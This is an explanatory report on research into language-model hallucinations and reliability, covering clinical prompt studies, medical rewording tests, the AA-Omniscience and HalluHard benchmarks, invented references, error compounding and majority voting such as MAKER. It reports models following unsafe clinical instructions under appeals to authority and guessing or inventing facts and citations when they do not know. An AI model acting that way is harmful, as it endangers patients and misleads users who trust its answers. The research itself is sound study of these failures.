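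A warning can also help when the prompt contains a dangerous order rather than a false fact. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on more than ten million clinical prompts, some of which pressured the model by appealing to authority. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that short reminders to check or escalate unsafe requests cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and that 19 of the 20 models improved.

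The experiment also measured repeatability by running the same prompt ten times. In 80.4% of these groups of ten runs, the model made the same type of choice every time. In some of the others, it switched between safe and harmful choices, so a hospital that tried one of those prompts once might have seen only the safe answer.

### An attempt to attribute errors to prompts or models

The Mount Sinai experiments measured the effect of changing a prompt. In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen went further and tried to determine whether hallucinations come from the prompt or the model. They tested five open models at a temperature of 0.7 on general questions and summaries, using 100 examples from each of three benchmarks.

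Each task came in five styles: a plain question, a question after some solved examples, a question with instructions to be concise and correct, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a vague or misleading version. The vague or misleading prompts led to hallucinations 38.3% of the time, compared with 18.1% for the step-by-step prompts.

The researchers calculated two scores from these rates:

PS = average of |rate with one prompt style − the model's average rate|

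MV = average of |one model's rate − the average rate of all models on the same prompt|

PS stands for Prompt Sensitivity and MV for Model Variability. Suppose a model hallucinates on 20% of tasks with four of the styles and 45% with the fifth. Its average rate is 25%, so the rates for the five styles differ from the average by 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20 percentage points. These differences average 8 points, which gives a PS of 0.08.

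A score is high if it is above the median of the five models and low if it is below. The median was 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV. A model's hallucinations are "prompt-dominant" if its PS is high and its MV is low, and "model-dominant" if the reverse is true. They are "mixed" if both scores are high and unclassified if both are low.

| | Hallucination rate | PS | MV | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
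| LLaMA 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed |
| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |

Mistral's label is wrong by the paper's own rule, because both its scores are below the median. The use of medians is a deeper problem, because some models will nearly always count as highly sensitive to prompts, even if all of them are very stable. Adding a few new models to the test could also change the supposed cause of another model's errors.

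PS also ranks the five models in the same order as their hallucination rates. Dividing each model's PS by its hallucination rate gives between 0.26 and 0.30, so the models were about equally sensitive relative to how often they hallucinated. LLaMA 2 may have a high PS simply because it made more errors, which left more room for its rate to vary.

MV has a similar flaw. It measures how far a model is from the average, so a model can have a high MV because it is better than the others. DeepSeek had the lowest hallucination rate of the five and the highest MV. Conversely, MV is zero if every model repeats the same popular myth. Anh-Hoang and colleagues treat such agreement as a sign that the prompt caused the error, but models trained on similar text can easily share a false belief. Most of the models in Google DeepMind's test failed the same clearly worded question about spatial reasoning.

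Both scores use average rates, so they miss changes to individual answers that cancel out. They also don't separate the effect of wording from that of sampling, which was switched on throughout.

The prompts differed in content as well as style. One misleading prompt suggests that the capital of Switzerland is Geneva, while the printed example of a step-by-step prompt already includes the right answer, Bern. Some of the gap between 38.3% and 18.1% may therefore come from this difference in content.

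There are further problems with the mathematics and the reporting:

- One formula estimates the chance of a hallucination for a given prompt and model by multiplying the chance for the prompt by the chance for the model. If every prompt and every model had a rate of 30%, the formula would give 9%.
- The paper gives hallucination rates for GPT-4 but also lists it among the models that the researchers did not evaluate.
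- LLaMA 2's rate on one benchmark is 34.6% in one table and 27.6% in another.
- The results describe step-by-step prompts as greatly reducing hallucinations, but a later passage explains why changing the style of prompt made little difference.

Even with these mistakes corrected, the two scores could not show which errors were caused by the prompt and which by the model, because many errors would disappear if either one were changed. LLaMA 2 often answered that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, while DeepSeek answered the same question correctly. If a clearer prompt had also corrected LLaMA 2, it would be equally true that the prompt caused the error and that the model did. The scores describe only how much average rates differ within a particular set of prompts and models.

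### Rewording clinical questions

Two studies from 2026 changed the wording of medical questions but not the facts. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on questions from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions, with 100 samples for each type of change. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% on the original questions to about 96% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and to 93–95% when the sentences were restructured.

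These figures give the share of responses that Alkaeed counts as valid, so they don't show how often a diagnosis changed. The paper is inconsistent about whether a valid response also has to be correct. In one clear example of a changed diagnosis, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker, then chose fluid on the lungs when the case was restructured. Some of the substitutions may also have altered the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". Software chose the replacements by measuring how similar words are, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss clinically important differences.

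*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) checked its rewordings much more carefully. It used 200 multiple-choice questions, half from DiagnosisQA and half from MedQA, whose questions follow the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o mini rewrote each question in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or rephrasing the final question. Three language-analysis models then tested whether the original and the rewording implied each other, and a rewording was kept only if it passed the test with at least two of the models. Two more models and a doctor reviewed the rewordings that passed, leaving 1,761 of the original 2,000.

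The researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took the most probable of the five answer letters as the model's choice, so random sampling did not affect the results. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of the questions, the model was right with at least one wording and wrong with another.

The second range is higher because each question had about nine rewordings, and a change on any one of them was enough for the question to count. For Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, 7% of rewordings changed the answer, and 20% of questions switched between right and wrong. If each rewording independently had a 7% chance of changing the answer, about 48% of questions would have had at least one change. The 20% excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, but the model was right on 80% of the original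 questions, so this probably explains only part of the gap between 48% and 20%. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from a minority of questions.

More accurate models were not consistently more stable. A version of Qwen3 8B trained on biomedical text had the highest accuracy on MedQA, at 72%, but it also switched its answers most often, on 37% of questions. The smallest general model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, switched least often, on 15% of questions, but it got only 29% of the original questions right, not much better than guessing among five options. Medical training had no consistent effect on stability.

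Rewording the final question was usually the most disruptive change. Replacing clinical terms with everyday language was also disruptive, especially on MedQA, while using abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice mattered less. A patient who describes symptoms in everyday language might therefore get a different answer than a doctor who enters the same facts in clinical terms.

Two features of the test may have made the models look less stable than they would be in practice. The models had to choose a letter without reasoning first, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. When the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B uncompressed on DiagnosisQA, only 3% of rewordings changed its answer, and its answers to 12% of questions switched between right and wrong. Removing the compression had a smaller effect or none on most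 of the other seven models they reran. All the models were small, so the percentages may not apply to leading commercial systems.

The models' confidence was a poor indicator of these changes, because a model could switch answers and remain about as confident as before. Confidence was also weakly related to accuracy. On MedQA, Qwen2.5 3B gave its chosen answers an average probability of 90% but was right 40% of the time.

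## Hallucination rates when every model gets the same prompt

Most of the medical experiments kept the model fixed and changed the prompt. Two benchmarks allow researchers to compare different models given the same prompt, so any difference in error rates must come from the models or the settings they run with. In AA-Omniscience, models give short factual answers and are instructed to admit when they don't know. In HalluHard, they write long answers with citations.

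### The questions and instruction in AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the first version at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and describe it in *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. Each question has one short answer that only an expert should know. For example, one asks how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, to one decimal place (24.8 million British thermal units).

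GPT-5 also repaired or removed ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several right answers, so the final version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough, so error rates on everyday questions are probably lower.

Every model gets the same instruction, with only the name of the topic changing. The instruction is to answer without an explanation and to be clear if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The test therefore includes one of the most common pieces of prompting advice. The models have no search tools or documents. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct,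 incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Each model normally takes the test once. When Jackson and colleagues ran it ten times on a sample of models, the overall scores hardly changed, though individual answers could still have changed.

### What the hallucination rate measures

The benchmark's best-known figure is its hallucination rate:

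hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Suppose two models each get 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
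| Model P | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| Model Q | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 50% |

Model Q has half the hallucination rate of Model P but gives twice as many wrong answers. An answer from Q has only an even chance of being right. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. P's net score is 70 and Q's is zero.

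Two real models show the same problem. In the first results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was 39% accurate, with a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was 16% accurate, with a rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 0.81 × 61, or about 49, of every 100 questions, and Haiku to 0.26 × 84, or about 22. Leaving aside partially correct answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. Haiku's hallucination rate was much lower because it abstained more, but its answers were no more trustworthy. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth by net score.

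The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Model P correctly answers one of the ten questions it used to decline, it has 81 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 9 abstentions. Its rate rises from 50% to 53%, although it makes no new errors.

This affects the company's main ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of a model's overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Model P would gain 0.10 points for the extra right answer and lose 0.13 for the higher hallucination rate. The ranking penalises errors, as Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to do, but it can also penalise a model for learning something. Subtracting points for each wrong answer, as the net score does, avoids this problem.

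### Rates for models released in 2026

Hallucination rates on the original questions varied widely. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, quotes Artificial Analysis's figures for five models: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. When GPT-5.5 led the accuracy ranking with 57%, the lowest hallucination rate listed was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. All these models received the same advice to admit ignorance, so the wording can't explain the differences. GPT-5.5 knew the most answers but usually guessed when it didn't know one, so it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions.

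In October 2026, the company introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models have lower net scores on this version, although the models haven't changed. Removing a question that a model answered correctly doesn't affect its hallucination rate, so hallucination rates should be easier to compare across versions than net scores, but they still come from different sets of questions.

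Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, both at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a more precise figure for Carbon but misreads it as the model hallucinating "4.2% of the time". Voss also reports that Carbon's rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon therefore failed to answer at most 55% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 4.2% of those, or at most 2.3% of all the questions.

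Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference means it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Since it failed to answer 21 correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57% (51% to 63% allowing for rounding). Carbon's accuracy can't be above about 66%, because its net score would then be among the three highest.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
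|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45 to 66 | 1 to 2 | 33 to 53 | 4% |

Fable gives more right answers and Carbon gives far fewer wrong ones. Neither is reliable in the strict sense on these questions.

Some very small models also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B is third on the current list, at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B was first on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. Models of this size store few facts, so they must have declined nearly every question they couldn't answer. Carbon's low rate is more impressive because Carbon also answered a substantial number of questions correctly. Its result supports Kalai and colleagues' view that a finished assistant doesn't have to hallucinate whenever it lacks a fact, since Carbon abstained after an ordinary instruction that many other models largely ignored.

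### How HalluHard checks citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers over several turns of conversation, rather than answers to short factual questions. It used 950 opening questions: 250 on law, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the rest from papers with more than 1,000.

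After the model answers an opening question, a second model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question ends with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. Unlike the AA-Omniscience instruction, the instruction for legal questions doesn't mention abstaining.

An automatic judge then picks out cited claims and checks five from each answer. It searches the web and reads the sources, including PDFs, to check whether each source exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports the whole claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but said that the test includes time-sensitive knowledge, while the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

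Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole answer instead. It counts the answer as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

The standard is strict enough that a true statement can count as a hallucination. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and a legal citation fails if it gives the wrong page. Two people checked more than 120 claims about research, and the judge's decisions matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

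The published results cover models released between August and December 2025. The table gives the hallucination rates for some of them.

| | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
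| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |

Without search, average rates ranged from 54% to 85%. Larger and newer models from the same company usually did better. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, as in the Mount Sinai experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1.

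The models receive the same prompt only for the opening question, because each follow-up depends on the earlier answers. The prompt for a later answer also contains everything the model has written so far, including its mistakes. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. Hallucination rates rose during conversations about law, research and medicine but fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-ups narrowed from building a program to fixing one part of it.

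### Why web search does not always help

Web search, which is a form of prompting in that it supplies information, halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking by more than a quarter. But Claude's rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but search had no visible benefit in either case.

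For research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail both checks.

| | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references, since a search result shows that a paper exists and gives its title. But supporting a detailed claim usually requires reading the paper, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. So a model could cite the right paper and still invent details of its findings. Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why Claude made fewer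 unsupported claims.

Search works much better when a short passage contains the whole answer. With search, GPT-5 with reasoning answers 95.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

A separate experiment suggests that models most need outside information when a question is about something real but obscure. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models tended to abstain when the item was invented and to answer wrongly when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, which encourages a guess. Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could suppress the signal to decline. The models in the Mount Sinai experiment accepted invented tests and diseases much more readily, but there the invention was one detail in a patient's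 case rather than the subject of the question.

### Invented references and other fading weaknesses

Repeating an old experiment with its original prompts on newer models also keeps the wording fixed. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou at Stanford University did this for 50 widely cited findings about language models. They tested 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to show how each effect changed with release date.

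A finding counted as expired if the trend line had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026. For example, an original error rate of 55% would have to fall to 11% or less. By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. The expired findings include mistakes in counting letters and a tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. A finding can expire even if some models still show a strong effect.

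How often models invent references is among the findings that are now out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, those models rarely invented a reference, though some other models still invent them. Better prompting can't explain the improvement, because the prompts were the same.

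Hallucinations in specialised subjects became less common but did not disappear, and models still invented names of software packages. The contrast with invented titles partly fits Kalai and Vempala's argument, which gives a statistical reason to expect errors about rarely mentioned facts but no such reason to expect invented titles.

Invented references remain common in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. These figures don't contradict the Stanford result. The 2025 papers predate the newest models, and many people use older or weaker ones. When millions of people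 use a tool, even a rare error can occur thousands of times, so these counts don't measure how often a model makes the mistake.

HalluHard's figures for bad references, 28% and 39% without search, look harder to reconcile with a near disappearance. However, they come from models released in late 2025, and they count real works cited with an incorrect detail as well as works that don't exist.

### How the prompt can change the comparison

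Models can rank differently when both the task and the prompt change. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. But on HalluHard, Haiku averaged 79.5% and GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 64.8%. Haiku may respond strongly when a prompt invites it to abstain and lose this advantage when a prompt asks for citations. However, the questions, answer lengths and scoring also differed, so these results don't show that the instruction caused the reversal.

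The two benchmarks also can't measure how much a better prompt would help any one model. GPT-5.5's rate of 86% was measured with a single instruction. A stronger instruction might have lowered it a lot or hardly at all, and comparing it with Grok's 17% doesn't show which. Measuring the effect requires running the same model on the same questions with different prompts.

*Calling the AI bluff*, a small test from September 2026, made this comparison for a different task. Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI services, asked 16 models to extract details such as prices and authors from web pages. Some of the details were missing, and each page contained a tempting substitute, such as an old price. One version of the prompt told the models to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, and the other omitted this instruction. The table gives the share of missing fields that the models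 filled with an invented answer.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 17% |
| Solar Pro 4 | 97% | 53% |
| Average of all 16 models | 71% | 20% |

The instruction lowered every model's hallucination rate, but the rates with it still ranged from 3% to 53%, so both the prompt and the model made a large difference. Each model ran only once with each prompt, on about 36 pages with missing fields, so small differences between models could be chance. The published rates also exclude the matching pages that contained the details, so they don't show whether the instruction made models omit answers they should have given.

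## Random errors removed by repeated sampling and voting

A language model can be right at nearly every step of a long answer and still have almost no chance of finishing without a mistake. In his 2024 Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this to argue against all models that write one token at a time. He wrote in his slides that such models "cannot be made factual" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

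### How errors multiply over a long answer

Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens,

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

| Length of answer | e = 1% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically zero | 0.005% |

A better prompt might lower e, but unless it lowers e to zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

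The formula assumes that e is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that an answer can never recover from a mistake. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Suppose a model writes 1,000-token answers and, on average, 0.1% of its tokens are errors. If the errors are independent, 37% of its answers are correct. If the errors all fall in 10% of the answers, where they make up 1% of the tokens, the other 90% are correct. The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were similarly concentrated on a minority of the prompts.

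Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and permanent in systems that check their work. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 10% chance at each token of getting back on track, the chance that it is on track at the end settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer is. Such recovery helps when only the final answer matters, as in a mathematics problem, but not when every sentence has to be true.

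Models that reason before they answer seem to recover from some of their mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, longer reasoning raised the accuracy of several models, whereas it would have lowered accuracy if each extra token only added risk of error.

Fridman suggested to LeCun that a model might tend toward the truth because most of its training text is presumably true. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover. This is a different argument because it predicts errors on unusual questions even when the answers are short.

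In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best one are no longer "pure" language models. Whether their success counts against his original claim therefore depends on whether sampling and selecting is a "major redesign" or just another way to use the same model.

### What a majority vote can correct

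The simplest way to select an answer is to ask the same question several times and take the most common reply. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency. The table shows how often the majority is right when a question has two possible answers and the runs are independent.

| Number of runs | One run is right 70% of the time | One run is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
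| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

For example, if three independent runs each have a 70% chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If each run has a 40% chance of being right, the vote is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

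Voting removes sampling errors and makes systematic errors more consistent. The right answer can win the vote even if the model gives it less than half of the time. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of runs and each of three wrong answers on 20%, the right answer will usually win. Voting fails when a single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Most sets of questions contain some that the model usually gets right and some that it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 20, with two possible answers to each question. A single run gets 64 right on average. Voting over 25 runs gets about 82 right, but further votes reduce the score towards 80, because the majority answer eventually becomes wrong on all 20 harder questions. A developer looking only at the overall score would see a large improvement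 and might not notice that answers to the harder questions had become less accurate.

### How MAKER completed a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle in which a single mistake at any step would have meant failure. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so the 20 disks in the experiment took 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

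MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. Since each call starts afresh, the model never has to read the thousands of earlier moves.

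For each move, MAKER keeps sampling replies until one has three more votes than any other. Suppose that a reply is right with probability p and that there is only one wrong alternative. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

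p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With a required lead of three votes, the right answer wins 93% of the time if each sample has a 70% chance of being right, and 23% of the time if that chance is 40%. Like an ordinary majority vote, the method works only if the model already favours the right answer.

On the puzzle, p was far higher. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and found error rates of around one in a thousand when its replies were short. The next table shows the effect of voting when the error rate is exactly one in a thousand.

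| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

In the actual run, MAKER made every move correctly. This is consistent with LeCun's formula for how errors compound, because voting made e so small that even a million steps were unlikely to include an error.

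Before counting votes, MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and samples another. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Such replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they clustered on certain moves. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers accepted long replies and used software to repair the format. Rejecting the long and badly formatted replies removed some of these double errors.

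One move still took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong replies, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk, and tried to put disk 13 on it. The replies differed in which end of the list they put disk 13, so they counted as different answers and split the votes for the mistake. The right answer eventually won, and extra samples confirmed that it was the most common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the prompt between votes could help, because a particular wording may keep causing the same mistake.

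### Why the cost grows slowly

The required lead grows logarithmically with the number of steps. If the model makes an error on one step in a thousand, a 95% chance of completing the whole task correctly requires a lead of two votes for a thousand steps, three for a million and four for a billion. The total number of samples grows roughly as s × ln s, where s is the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a little more sampling per step.

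This holds only if each call handles a single step. When a call handles many steps, a reply counts as a correct vote only if every step is right, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% per step, giving each call 1,000 moves would make the million-move puzzle more than ten thousand times as expensive.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets MAKER as a case of redundancy, the principle that lets engineers send messages accurately over noisy channels. Its theory doesn't extend to models that debate each other, because a model can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

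### Why the Towers of Hanoi suits voting

Several features of the puzzle suit this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each step then has exactly one right move, and a short prompt contains everything the model needs to find it. Correct replies match exactly, so a program can count the votes without judging whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. The moves are similar to each other, which keeps the error rate steady. Because the researchers knew the right moves, they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required lead before paying for the full run.

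An ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how reliably a language model can carry out many steps, not to find a new way to solve the puzzle.

They also tried a more general version in which the model itself splits a task into parts and votes on the split. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication also has fixed rules and exact answers. It isn't clear how to split a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion into steps that a model nearly always gets right, and voting can't be relied on to correct a mistake in the split itself.

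### When repeated answers agree on a mistake

GPT-4.1 mini did much worse on questions that need expert knowledge. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models. The answers were collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The table shows how often at least 80% of the 50 answers agreed on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and how often the majority was wrong when they did.

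| | At least 80% agreement | Majority wrong in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% to 67% | 36% to 43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers across repeated samples but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Someone who trusted its answers whenever they agreed would have been wrong almost half the time.

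Different prompts often led to the same mistake. GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the questions, no matter who prompted it, although on average only two or three people tried each question with each model. Some of these questions may be faulty, since Ding found a few that seemed ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. Even so, the result suggests that voting over a few ordinary rewordings would not remove most systematic errors.

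The order of the options also affected the answers. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions into two new random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was the same option in all the orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's was on 56%. Some of the agreement between runs therefore came from a preference for certain positions. Anyone who uses voting on multiple-choice questions can detect this preference by shuffling the options between runs.

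These models date from 2025 and don't reason before answering unless the prompt asks them to. Ding also ran a smaller test with three Claude models that do reason, asking 48 of the questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of wrong answers was 20%. The samples are too small for a precise comparison, but reasoning didn't remove the problem.

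Agreement among samples can still save money. Ding calculated that stopping once a clear majority emerged would have used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

### Voting with several models

If one model favours a wrong answer, others might outvote it, but only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The most accurate models, which a developer would most want to include in a vote, are therefore the least likely to correct each other.

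The overlap between pairs of models isn't enough to predict how a whole panel will do. In the following example, three models answer four questions.

| | Panel 1: models that are wrong | Panel 2: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C | none |
| Question 2 | A | A and B |
| Question 3 | B | A and C |
| Question 4 | C | B and C |

In both panels, each model gets two questions wrong, and each pair of models has one wrong question in common. But a majority vote gets three questions right in Panel 1 and only one in Panel 2. In Panel 2, at least one model gets each question right, so someone who knew which model to trust on each question could get all four right. In Panel 1, every model gets Question 1 wrong, so nobody could get it right by choosing among their answers.

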